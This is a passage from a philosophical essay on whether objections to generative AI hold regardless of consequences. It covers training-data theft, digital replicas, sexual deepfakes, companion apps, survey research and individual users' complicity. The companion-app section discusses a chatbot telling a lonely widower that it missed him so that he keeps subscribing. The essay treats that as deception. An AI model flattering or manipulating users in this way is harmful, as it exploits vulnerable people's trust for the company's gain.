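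A constraint also forbids using people once to stop others from doing it twice. This puzzles philosophers, because if using people is so bad, it seems that one ought to prevent as much of it as possible. The usual reply is that a constraint limits what each person may do and does not require anyone to minimise the total. So a campaigner who thinks that image generators rob artists should not use one to make a poster against them, even if the poster would put a thousand people off using them.

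Some constraints are absolute. As McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note in *Deontological ethics*, Catholic moralists have long taught that deliberately killing the innocent is wrong in every circumstance. Other philosophers think a constraint may give way, especially to avert a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a rule that holds only up to a certain point a threshold constraint. Such a constraint is still much stronger than a pro tanto reason. If the rule against theft were only a pro tanto reason, you could take £100 from a stranger whenever you knew someone who needed it slightly more. A threshold constraint forbids that, but lets you take the stranger's car to get a dying child to hospital.

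Someone who breaks a constraint for a good enough reason still owes something to the person it protected. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She does nothing wrong, but she ought to pay for the furniture.

### Whether cures would be enough

The charge that training is theft is hard to treat as an absolute objection, because hardly anyone thinks it wrong to steal bread for a starving child. If developers did steal, a large enough benefit, most obviously in medicine or science, could in principle justify it.

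The benefit would have to be large and the taking necessary. One good cancer drug might matter more than a great many unpaid royalties, but necessity is harder to show. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned from structures that biologists had put in a public database for others to use. It didn't need scraped novels, so its success can't justify scraping them. General-purpose language models are a better example, because they did learn from books and websites and scientists use them in research. But their makers would have to show that they could not have asked or paid. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after they sued, though it could not have paid that much when it was new.

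Necessity justifies taking only so much. A hiker who must burn a stranger's chairs to survive the cold may do so, but she has no need to drink the stranger's whisky. Similarly, if medical research excused training a model on other people's books, it would not obviously excuse selling the same model to write birthday verses. The company could reply that drinking whisky uses it up, whereas writing verses with a trained model takes nothing further from anybody. That is a fair reply to an author who complains about the verses, but not to one who still hasn't been paid for the use of their books in training.

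There is also a case for setting the threshold higher than the benefits alone would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* argues that nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even a very bad one whose policies may kill thousands. Some gun owner always thinks the current leader is bad enough, so no leader would be safe if people acted on their own judgement. AI companies are in a similar position, because every developer expects its product to do a great deal of good. A refuser who dismisses a company's forecast of cures may still care about consequences but distrust the people making the forecast.

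### A model with its faults corrected

Suppose a cooperative builds a model that writes and draws as well as its rivals. It uses work only from writers and artists who agreed and were paid. Its data labellers earn good wages, know in advance what they will be reading and can see a counsellor. It has paid for a wind farm that nobody else would have built, and it gives an income to artists who lose work to the model.

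| Objection | What the cooperative has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | It obtained consent and paid | Nothing, if the artists had a real choice |
| Exploitation | It pays well and hides nothing | Somebody still has to read abusive text |
| Displacement | It makes up the lost income | Loss of the work itself |
| Dignity | Nothing, except that it no longer takes expression without asking | Little effort, and much that nobody meant |
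| Environment | It adds clean power | Mining for the chips; wind power that could have replaced coal |

The phrase "a real choice" matters because artists may each agree to something they would reject as a group. Suppose the cooperative offers 10,000 illustrators €500 each, and each will lose €5,000 in commissions once the model exists. No single refusal will stop the model, so each illustrator is €500 better off if she signs. If they all sign, each is €4,500 worse off than if none had. Compensation removes the financial loss in this case, but letting the illustrators vote would respect them more.

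The remaining entries under exploitation and the environment are ordinary harms, of a kind that police work and phones also involve. The dignity objection still holds almost entirely, but it applies much more strongly when the cooperative's model imitates a dead man's voice than when it drafts the minutes of a parish council, which nobody is likely to mind.

### Replicas of performers and the dead

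In 2022 Vanity Fair reported that James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader, had agreed to let a company recreate his younger voice with AI. It's hard to see whom this wronged. If a studio did the same to an actor who had refused, it would wrong him even if it disclosed this in the credits, so the wrong is the lack of consent. The consent has to be fairly specific, since an actor who agrees to one film has not agreed to advertise insurance. The contract that ended the Hollywood actors' strike in 2023 requires studios to describe how they intend to use a digital replica.

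The dead can't agree to new uses of their voices. For *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville had software imitate Bourdain's voice reading a few lines he had written. Viewers learned this only from interviews. Neville said he had consulted Bourdain's widow and literary executor, but Bourdain's former wife denied having approved it. Most of the anger came from people who had believed they were hearing Bourdain, and a caption would have prevented much of it because the words were his own.

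In 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, showed an Arizona court a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed his killer and spoke of forgiveness. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script, and she said it expressed what her brother would have felt rather than what she did. She was entitled to tell the court that he would have forgiven the man. But only the victim can forgive on his own behalf, and the video made her testimony look like his act. A caption would not have helped, because everybody knew they were watching an AI likeness. The judge praised the video before sentencing the killer to ten and a half years.

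### Sexual images of real people

In early 2026 British and European regulators opened investigations after users used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Such a picture of a woman is wrong because she hasn't consented to it. Deception isn't the main wrong, since she would have the same complaint if the picture were clearly labelled as fake, and the picture doesn't involve an act that only a person can perform. A child can't consent, so nothing could make such a picture of a child acceptable.

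Most people think it wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone even for private use, but they don't condemn private sexual fantasies, and the person may never learn of either. Carl Öhman, who studies the ethics of technology, calls this the pervert's dilemma. One difference is that a picture can leak. Öhman argues that we should judge the practice as a whole, which overwhelmingly targets women and helps keep them unequal. Both answers rely partly on consequences. A simpler answer is that a person is entitled to decide who makes sexual pictures of her, just as she decides who may see her undressed. On this view, the viewer's pleasure doesn't count in favour of the picture at all.

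This is the best candidate for an absolute constraint on a use of generative AI. No real user averts a catastrophe by making such a picture, though a philosopher could perhaps invent a case in which nothing else would avert one. However, the rule is much older than the technology and also forbids the same picture made by hand.

### Apologies, condolences and vows

In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed its students a message about looking after one another. A line at the bottom disclosed that it was a paraphrase of text from ChatGPT. The students were furious and the office apologised, although nobody had deceived the students or violated anyone's consent.

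People do not have to write such words themselves. Couples have married for centuries in words that Thomas Cranmer put in the *Book of Common Prayer*, and their promises bind them as firmly as any they could have written. Everyone knows where the words came from, as with a shop-bought card, and the speakers adopt them as their own.

Apologies are harder to delegate because part of apologising is working out what one did. A husband who asks a chatbot how to phrase his apology may know what he is sorry for. If he asks it what he should be sorry for, copies out the answer and thinks no more about it, he hasn't apologised, however well it is worded. The same goes for vows that a couple promise to write for each other, since most of their value is in the attention each gives the other. The Vanderbilt students could reasonably conclude that nobody in the office had stopped to think about them.

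"Only a person can do this" usually means that the machine's version doesn't count, in the way that nobody can do your exercise for you. It usually isn't a constraint on using the machine. The wrong lies in letting someone believe that the machine's version counts, or in sending generated text to someone who is owed an apology. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) makes a related point about weighty decisions. Conscience normally makes a manager spend time on a decision to dismiss somebody, and handing it to a machine that feels nothing "seems like cheating". It also lets her blame the program afterwards. She can avoid both faults by reading the model's advice and then making up her own mind.

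### Machine companions

Companion apps such as Replika offer a friend or partner who is always free to talk. Suppose Harold, a widower of 84, talks to one every evening and sleeps better for it. He has consented and knows it is a program. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that such apps relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier at the end, though lonely people may use it more.

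Someone who objects to the app whatever its benefits will say that Harold has the feeling of friendship without a friend. That may well be true, since a friend chooses to spend the evening with you when she could be elsewhere, and could be hurt if you forgot her birthday. But if Harold knows this and prefers the app to being alone, he misses something without wronging anybody. Taking the app away without offering him company would be cruel.

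The company that runs the app is easier to criticise. If its program tells Harold that it missed him all day, the company is lying to him to keep him subscribing, and he may half believe it. He knows in general that the program is software, but that does not excuse the lie, just as knowing that salesmen flatter does not make their flattery honest. The wrong is the deception, which the company could stop without closing the app. The objection is stronger when the user is a lonely 13-year-old, who knows less about what friendship ought to be like.

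### Pictures but not code

Anti-Entropics' *Against Abstinence And Image Gen* (2026), an essay by an artist who works in software engineering, calls image and video generators an "abhorrent scourge" that no artist can use in good faith. But most of the digital artists the writer knows to be taking up AI use language models to write software for their work, and the essay treats this as a matter of weighing the drawbacks.

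The argument starts from Karl Marx, who described capitalism as gathering up the work of separate people so that an owner can profit from it. Factories did this to bootmakers and tailors. The essay accepts that factory production is soulless, but a coat is mostly for keeping warm, so it doesn't need a soul. The essay argues that a picture's whole value lies in how it looks, and that the waxy faces and too-perfect lighting of a generated picture always show how it was made. It adds that this look has become inseparable from the far right, which fills its propaganda with such images. The essay treats code as normally closer to the coat, with exceptions such as algoraves, parties where musicians write code live to make the music.

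Two of these premises are weak. People often can't see how a picture was made, as the experiments with false labels suggest, and models are making fewer of the errors that give their pictures away. The political association looks like a historical accident. Many people connect the German blackletter typeface Fraktur with the Nazis, for example, though the Nazis banned it in 1941. This part of the objection would no longer hold if generators came to produce every style and the far right lost interest in them, so it depends on circumstances, though it is presented as absolute.

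The distinction between tools and works is better. A game designer who has a model write the routine that saves a player's progress isn't offering that routine to anyone as her own expression, so Chiang's complaint that nobody meant it has little force. But the distinction doesn't answer the objection to taking people's work to train models, because coding models learned from other people's programs.

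### What surveys have found

Surveys suggest that objections to AI that hold regardless of consequences are common but apply to a limited range of uses. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people to explain their verdicts on various uses and sorted their reasons into those about costs and benefits and those about rules, such as the idea that human contact is better. Rule-based reasons were most common for an AI primary-school teacher, at 30%, and an AI lawyer, at 22%. For IT support, more than 90% of reasons concerned costs and benefits.

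The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants judged each job twice, the second time imagining that AI did it better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. According to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), another 12% stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, against 2.17 for file clerks. Athletes scored 5.52, which suggests that the scale also reflects whether automation seems pointless, since a robot winning a race would not wrong the human runners. With about 25 ratings per occupation, the exact ranking is not very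 reliable.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested which qualities make a use of AI seem unacceptable. Their 589 American participants each considered 12 uses from a list of 100. They ticked any of five descriptions that applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31. A romance with an AI robot was most often called unnatural, at 97%.

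Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. Adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%, so dishonesty and unnaturalness matter to people beyond their estimates of risk and benefit. But they seem to work more like reasons that benefits can outweigh than like constraints. On the figures Eriksson and colleagues give for personal uses, a use that everybody called unnatural, and nothing else, would score about 2.3. If everybody also called it beneficial, it would score about 5.0, on the acceptable side of neutral. However, averages can hide a minority who would reject a use whatever its benefits. The link between the five qualities and acceptability is also weaker than it looks, because people who dislike a use may attribute more faults to it. When the researchers corrected for this very cautiously, the five qualities explained 46.6%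 of the variation.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines the minority who oppose uses of AI and will not change their minds. The researchers analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found levels of moral language about AI comparable to those for vaccines and genetically modified food. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. They also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use, and most opponents passed three tests of moral conviction. If "most" means just over half, those who will not change their minds make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI passed the tests, but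 not most opponents of the fourth use it studied.

The tests come from older research on moral convictions. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, put similar questions to 636 Germans. Opponents are insensitive to consequences if they would ban the technology "regardless of how great the benefits and how small the risks". They are insensitive to quantity if they think a little of it is as wrong as a lot, and universalists if they think it is wrong even in a country where everyone approves of it.

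In the last study, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back, 75 and 573 days after the surveys, to do a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. According to another abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, each one-standard-deviation rise in moralisation was associated with 42% less AI use. Participants' moral opposition was therefore reflected in their behaviour, although people who had never liked using AI may also have been readier to condemn it.

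### Whether opponents are rationalising

Rationalising means looking for reasons to support a conclusion one has already reached. The earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape later rationalisations about its effects. Suppose Paul says he avoids chatbots because of the water they use. When he is told that a year of questions uses 22 litres, he says instead that chatbots make things up. When a friend shows him that they have become more accurate, he says that writing is supposed to be a struggle. We might reasonably suspect that he would find another reason if this one were answered too.

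The research gives this suspicion some support. Opponents in the surveys typically gave practical reasons, though most said practical facts would not change their minds. Their attitudes to quite different uses were also correlated, as if one general feeling lay behind them all. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, people who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed on how its risks compared with those of other uses, but hardly agreed on how its benefits compared. Perhaps people who dislike a use are reluctant to see its benefits.

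Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, suspects professional ethicists of something similar. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who compares moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. Bracanović recalls that in the early 1990s several ethicists condemned a couple for conceiving a baby whose bone marrow might save their dying daughter, saying they were treating the baby merely as a means. Few people now object to the practice. The example is a good warning against invoking Kant too quickly, but Bracanović admits that he has no direct data on AI ethicists and grants that many of their concerns are legitimate.

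People who hold a considered moral constraint would also be unmoved by benefits. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked whether machines should ever make decisions about life and death without human control. The paper treats a firm no as principled opposition and deliberately separates it from worries about how such weapons would perform. It would be odd to dismiss the same firmness about AI art as a rationalisation.

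The other evidence is ambiguous too. Someone who thinks developers stole the training data objects to every use of the resulting models for the same reason, so her attitudes to AI art and AI lawyers should be correlated. A model can be safe and beneficial even if its makers trained it without permission, so someone who would drop her objection if they had permission may truthfully answer that benefits wouldn't change her mind. People also offer the reasons they expect others to accept. The psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross found that most strong supporters of the death penalty said they backed it because it deterred crime, but over 90% would still have backed it if it did not. Many of them probably thought that murderers deserved to die, a reason they hadn't mentioned.

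Opponents who pass all three tests of conviction are claiming more than the argument from theft can support, unless they answered in a hurry, as people often do in surveys. Someone whose objection rests on consent should object less to generative AI in a country where everybody, including the artists, approves. Scale should matter to them too, since most people who reject murder absolutely still think two murders are worse than one.

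People who answer in a hurry can sound more absolute than they are. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who said that no economic gain could justify, for example, clearing an ancient forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples made some of them less absolute. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes such convictions as "strong opinions, weakly held". Some people who reject AI whatever its benefits may likewise never have imagined a benefit as large as a cure for their own child. If they would make an exception for such a benefit, they hold a threshold constraint, which is a respectable position.

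In August 2026, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) asked in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* whether people are justified in holding such convictions, rather than where the convictions come from. She accepts that a rule-based objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things. That is the better question, because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. People have condemned both slavery and homosexuality with the same firmness, rightly in the first case and wrongly in the second, so we have to look at their reasons.

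Asking Paul about the Lyon cooperative is one way to do that. If he would happily use its model, his real objection was to how the other models were made, and nobody should have expected a forecast of benefits to answer it. If he would still refuse to read the model's novels because he wants a person to have meant what he reads, that is a reason for him to avoid them, but it doesn't make it wrong for others to read them. If he goes back to talking about the water, his friend's suspicion was probably right.

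## Whether an individual user shares in the wrong

If AI companies wronged people by taking books from pirate sites or underpaying labellers, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not necessarily wronged them too, since she copied no books and hired nobody. People who think she shares in the wrong usually argue either that her use makes things worse or that it involves her in the wrong even if it changes nothing.

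The strength of these arguments depends on the user, so four hypothetical users serve as examples. Nina pays $20 a month for a chatbot. Martin asks a free chatbot 30 short questions a day. Owen runs an open-weight model at home, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Joan drafts reports with AI because her manager told her to.

### A one-in-a-million chance

In *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) discusses a man who drives a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday afternoon just for fun. The drive seems unlikely to make any flood or drought worse. Sinnott-Armstrong surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and finds none that he thinks defensible. He thinks governments have the duty to act. But he also allows that it is morally better not to waste petrol, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps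 feel ashamed. By the same reasoning, Nina's subscription may be regrettable without being wrong.

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the standard reply, using the example of buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers then change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more chickens. Each customer's expected effect, the size of the possible effect multiplied by its probability, is therefore one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger one makes the chance smaller and the effect bigger in the same proportion.

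Suppose that an AI company builds one new computing cluster for every million subscribers, and that each cluster emits 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Nina's subscription has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the building of a new cluster. Her expected effect is a millionth of 50,000 tonnes, or 50 kilograms a year, which is also her share if the million subscribers divide the emissions equally.

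Whether Nina makes a difference depends on the final number of subscribers. Being the millionth customer is irrelevant, because the next person to sign up would have taken her place. If the total is exactly 40,000,000, the absence of any one subscriber would have meant one cluster fewer, but at 40,300,000 it would have changed nothing. Nina doesn't know the total, so her chance of making a difference is still one in a million. Kagan accepts that if she knew it would be 40,300,000, he would have no objection on these grounds.

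The same method converts emissions into expected deaths. Bressler estimated one extra death for every 4,434 tonnes emitted. At that rate, the 1.3 kilograms from Martin's year of questions have about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of causing a death by 2100, roughly the chance that a 25-mile drive on American roads kills somebody. Hausfather's use of coding agents carries about the same risk as driving nearly 7,000 miles. Most people would accept the smaller risk for a modest benefit but would want a better reason for the larger one.

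### Spare stock and growing demand

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the expected effect of a purchase is usually far below the average effect. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The rest go cheaply to a neighbour as stove fuel. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each customer should expect to cause about one extra shirt. But we know that sales never come near 18,000, so the expected effect is close to zero.

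Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Supermarkets sell off meat that has gone out of date, and American ranchers who lease public land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef. AI companies have buffers too, since they keep spare machines and plan data centres years ahead. A company that already builds as fast as it can get chips and grid connections is like the ranchers, so it won't build another cluster because Nina subscribes. Her subscription only makes everybody's answers arrive slightly more slowly.

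This is a good objection whenever we know the buffer is there. But Richard's sales are flat, while demand for chatbots has been growing. Suppose subscriptions rise by a million a month and a new cluster opens every month. Nina's subscription then brings each opening forward by a millionth of a month, about 2.6 seconds. A cluster emits roughly 4 kilograms in that time, so over a year she adds 50 kilograms, which is again the average. No builder really starts 2.6 seconds early, and her subscription most likely still has no effect. But a company that keeps passing thresholds is often close to one, and outsiders can't tell when. Norcross, who made an argument like Kagan's, has also replied that objections of this kind fail.

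Budolfson's electricity example is less convincing. He says that a person who turns off her lights should expect essentially no effect on how much power the stations produce. But wires don't store electricity, so the power used to answer Martin's question must come from a generator working slightly harder or from other customers getting slightly less.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky describes another of Budolfson's arguments. If one drive pushes the atmosphere past a tipping point, someone else's drive would have done so a moment later, so the first driver changed only the timing. Nefsky answers that emissions might peak just as they reach a tipping point, in which case every earlier drive would have made a difference, though she thinks this very unlikely. A simpler answer is that much of the carbon dioxide from a drive stays in the air for centuries, so it raises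 every later total, including the highest.

Expected effects are much smaller for the other wrongs. A company collects books once for all its customers, so it would have collected about as many without Nina as a customer. Nothing she does now can have caused a company to copy a novel in 2021, so if her money supports theft, it can only support future theft.

### Helping

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether one person's act makes a difference. She uses Derek Parfit's example of ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the driver will share the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man one more drop, which he won't notice, yet it would be terrible if everybody kept their pint for that reason.

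Kagan denies that many acts can together make a noticeable difference when no single one does. Suppose no single drop of water ever changed how a thirsty man felt. He would then have to give the same answer each time we asked whether he was still in agony, and he would still say yes after drinking a full pint. So some drop must make a noticeable difference, and each donor has a chance of supplying it.

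Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues instead that an act can help without making a difference. A pint of water helps if the men might go without relief because too few people give, and might get it because enough people do. The pint would be superfluous if a rescue team had already brought all the water they needed. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, asks why anyone should care about helping if the outcome would have been the same without their help.

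On Nefsky's view, the reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the contribution is larger and when the outcome is more open. Hardly anybody thinks enough people might stop using generative AI to make it disappear, so someone who gives up chatbots for that purpose has only a weak reason of this kind. Whether developers will pay labellers better is more open, and customers who leave over it may help even if no single departure is decisive.

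### Taking part in a wrong

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for what they do together even when no individual makes a difference. His example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand bombers attacked the city, and it would have burned even if any one of them had turned back. Each airman meant to do his part in a joint attack, and Kutz thinks this intention makes him accountable for the attack.

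His account fits an engineer who helped write a program that collects pirated books, even if a colleague would have written it had the engineer refused. It fits Nina poorly, because she only wants to practise her Spanish and doesn't intend to help the company collect books.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds a deeper problem. If someone doubts that giving her pint of water would do any good, telling her that she would be doing her part to relieve the men doesn't answer her doubt. If giving counts only because it expresses concern, she could express just as much by holding up a banner and keeping the water. Similarly, if giving up chatbots matters only as an expression of solidarity with artists, Nina could wear a badge and keep her subscription.

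Two other philosophers, Wieland and van Oeveren, drop the requirement of intention. They say that a person takes part in a harm if she contributes to something that causes it, where it does so because enough other people contribute too. Nina's $20 adds to the company's revenue, which helps to pay for the next round of scraping, so on their view she takes part. Nefsky replies that taking part sounds like a moral reason only because we assume that the contribution is of some use. Nina's may well be, but then the argument depends on its usefulness.

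Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. Someone who contributes to another person's wrong is usually less to blame than the person who commits it. How much less depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributes, how much her contribution matters and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also require that the contribution could have made a causal difference. On this account, a user is not complicit in copying that was over before she signed up, unless the company was counting on customers like her. The exception would cover a man who buys stolen bicycles every Saturday, even though each theft is over before he buys. It matters for generative AI because companies scrape and train in the expectation that people will use the result.

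But the bicycle thief depends on a few regular buyers, while Nina is one of many millions of customers. She doesn't share the company's aims, and much of her money pays for things that wrong nobody. Even if the scraping was a serious wrong, she ranks near the bottom of Lepora and Goodin's scale.

### Benefiting from a wrong

Suppose that while you are away, a man with a grudge against your neighbour Ahmed diverts the stream from Ahmed's field to yours. Your wheat doubles and his fails. You have done nothing wrong, but it would be shabby to deplore the crime and keep all the extra wheat while Ahmed goes hungry. The philosopher Daniel Butt argued in a 2007 article that people who gain from an injustice may owe its victims something even if they had no part in it. He thought that if we really condemn an injustice, we should want its effects undone, and we can't consistently want that while keeping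 everything we gained from it.

Butt's argument applies to finished wrongs, which the argument from expected effects can't cover. It applies to Owen as much as to Nina, because his model probably learned from the same sort of books. But it doesn't require either of them to stop. You may eat the wheat if you compensate Ahmed, and letting it rot would do him no good. Similarly, authors gain nothing if Owen deletes his model. The argument supports paying them, for example through a levy on AI companies.

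The debt is also hard to measure. Ahmed lost his crop, whereas an author whose novel a company copied still has the novel and has perhaps lost only a fee. Owen's gain from that novel, one of millions, is too small to calculate. Doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without asking her, and researchers used them to test the polio vaccine. Few people think that parents should have refused the vaccine, but many think that the companies that sold her cells owed her family money. One of those companies settled with her estate in 2023. It seems sensible to treat AI the same way, with those who gained most owing most of the debt.

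### The four users compared

| User | What the use adds | Complicity, on Lepora and Goodin's scale | Wrongful benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina, who pays | Money, electricity and a sign of demand | Slight: a free choice, but a tiny contribution | Yes |
| Martin, who doesn't pay | Electricity, a sign of demand and perhaps his data | Slighter, unless his data is worth more than he costs | Yes |
| Owen, with a model at home | A little electricity and one more download | Almost none | Yes, as much as Nina |
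| Joan, whose manager requires AI | Much the same as Nina, on her employer's account | Mostly her employer's | Mostly her employer's |

It is unclear whether Martin's free use hurts or helps an industry he disapproves of. He pays nothing and costs the company money, but companies can point to high usage when they raise money, and they often get data from free users in return. De Fine Licht (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, points out that students who treat a chatbot as a study partner may tell it their hopes and weaknesses, which they would not otherwise give to a software company.

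Owen has the best case for thinking he does nothing wrong. De Fine Licht suggests that tools based on open models are further removed from the original wrongdoing, which reduces the taint on some theories of complicity. Still, the developer may count Owen's download as a success, and an open model trained on pirated books isn't the "vegan model" that Willison hoped for.

Being told to do something doesn't always excuse it. A nurse should refuse to falsify a patient's records even if her manager insists. But Joan could lose her job if she refused, and her manager would give the reports to a colleague. She can object to the policy and avoid praising it. It would be harsh to ask more of her unless the work itself wronged somebody, for example by putting a real person's face in a pornographic film.

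### De Fine Licht for and against bans

Karl de Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has argued both for and against universities letting students use generative AI. His 2024 article defended bans.

1. Universities have strong moral reasons not to compromise students' learning and well-being unnecessarily.
2. They also have strong moral reasons not to take part in, or directly contribute to, morally bad processes.
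3. Unrestricted student use of generative AI compromises learning and well-being unnecessarily.
4. It also involves universities in morally bad processes, such as exploitation, pollution and the misuse of students' data.
5. So universities have strong moral reasons not to allow it.

He made the case mainly for universities short of money whose staff, students and administrators support a ban after a fair discussion. Such universities can't train their teachers properly, and he thought even ten hours with a tool would not be enough to teach it well. He was defending a minority position. McDonald and colleagues examined the guidance of 116 American research universities and found that 63% encouraged the use of AI and 27% discouraged or limited it.

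A year later de Fine Licht argued against his own argument. The claim about morally bad processes can mean that a university's use makes the harm worse. He thinks this is too weak to support a ban, because companies build their models for everybody and one university's share of the harm is practically zero. The claim can also mean that a university shouldn't take part even if its use changes nothing. But universities depend on computers, which contain some metals from mines that pollute rivers and exploit workers. If taking part is enough to justify a ban, a university would have to give up its computers too, and then it could hardly teach anyone.

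It is too quick to dismiss the harm as "practically zero". If 30,000 students at one university each asked as many questions as Martin, they would emit 39 tonnes a year, which on Bressler's estimate has about a 1 in 114 chance of causing a death. De Fine Licht has a stronger case that other things matter more. The university would save as much carbon if 53 of its professors each gave up one return flight between San Francisco and New York. He also doubts that bans reduce use, because students may carry on in secret, and he points out that the poorest are the least able to afford tools that protect their data.

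The argument from computers is more interesting because he had already answered it. Discussing phones and computers in 2024, he wrote that doing wrong in one area doesn't become acceptable because it is hard to do right in another. Both articles have a point. If taking part in exploitation breaks a moral constraint, a university would find it very hard to justify keeping its computers. But the argument he criticises is only that universities have a strong pro tanto reason to restrict AI. They could have just as strong a reason to give up computers and still be right to keep them, because they can't teach without them. So the comparison refutes a rule against ever taking part in exploitation, but it leaves open whether giving up chatbots would also be too great a sacrifice.

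He thinks it might. A ban could put students at a disadvantage relative to peers elsewhere, so the university may face a real dilemma. He recommends that universities buy licensed tools and jointly press AI companies for better pay and cleaner power. He expects them to have some influence because the companies depend on universities for staff.

### Phones, cotton and meat

A natural repair is to say that people should avoid taking part in serious wrongs when they can do so without much sacrifice. This would explain why nobody has to give up her computer, but whether the distinction is principled depends on what else the rule would forbid.

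Phones contain cobalt, much of which comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where human rights groups have found children working in the mines. Most people would find it very hard to do without a phone, because banks, employers and schools expect them to have one, but they can easily avoid replacing a working phone every year. So under the principle, owning a phone is permissible but upgrading every year is wrong, which seems about right.

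Cotton is similar. About a fifth of the world's cotton has come from Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has forced Uyghurs to work, and a shopper usually can't tell which shirts contain it. Tracing every shirt would take hours and often fail. But she could buy fewer clothes, or buy them second-hand, with little sacrifice.

Factory-farmed meat is an uncomfortable case for this principle. Most people in rich countries could give it up without much sacrifice, and the suffering is enormous. If Nina's subscription is wrong under the principle, her chicken sandwich is worse. Some people will take this as proof that the principle is too demanding, while a vegetarian will say that it is right and that most people behave badly. But someone who refuses chatbots because of exploited workers and eats factory-farmed chicken without a thought can't appeal to this principle unless he thinks animals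 hardly matter.

So the principle is demanding, but it avoids the absurd result that de Fine Licht described. Its results vary from person to person. A retired man can avoid AI without losing anything, while a freelance translator who refuses it may lose her clients. The results also change over time, because refusing gets harder as companies build AI into more products. When users have no real choice, the blame moves to the companies that left them without one, so pushing AI on people doesn't excuse those companies.

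However, the fact that something is easy to avoid is not by itself a reason to avoid it. Anyone could easily avoid wearing green, for example. The principle still needs another argument to show that a user takes part in the wrong, and for Owen that argument is hard to find.

Nefsky found a dilemma much like de Fine Licht's in arguments about the climate. She describes Ms Lavish, who drives her enormous car for fun most Sundays and often flies on holiday, and Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One of Lavish's drives may emit as much as one of Green's and give as much pleasure, so any argument that judges drives one at a time, whether by expected effects or by complicity, must condemn both or neither. Nefsky thinks our duty is instead to avoid such acts enough of the time. She says the same about coffee that isn't fair trade,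 where an occasional cup is fine but a daily habit is not.

The view that only excessive use is wrong fits the objection to AI's emissions very well. Under this view, occasional use is acceptable, but generating hundreds of video clips a day and deleting most of them is not. The view fits the objection about theft less well, since nobody thinks it is fine to buy a stolen bicycle now and then. A refuser who believes that developers stole books will probably want to abstain completely, but she still has to show that using AI is like buying a stolen bicycle.

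### Example and power

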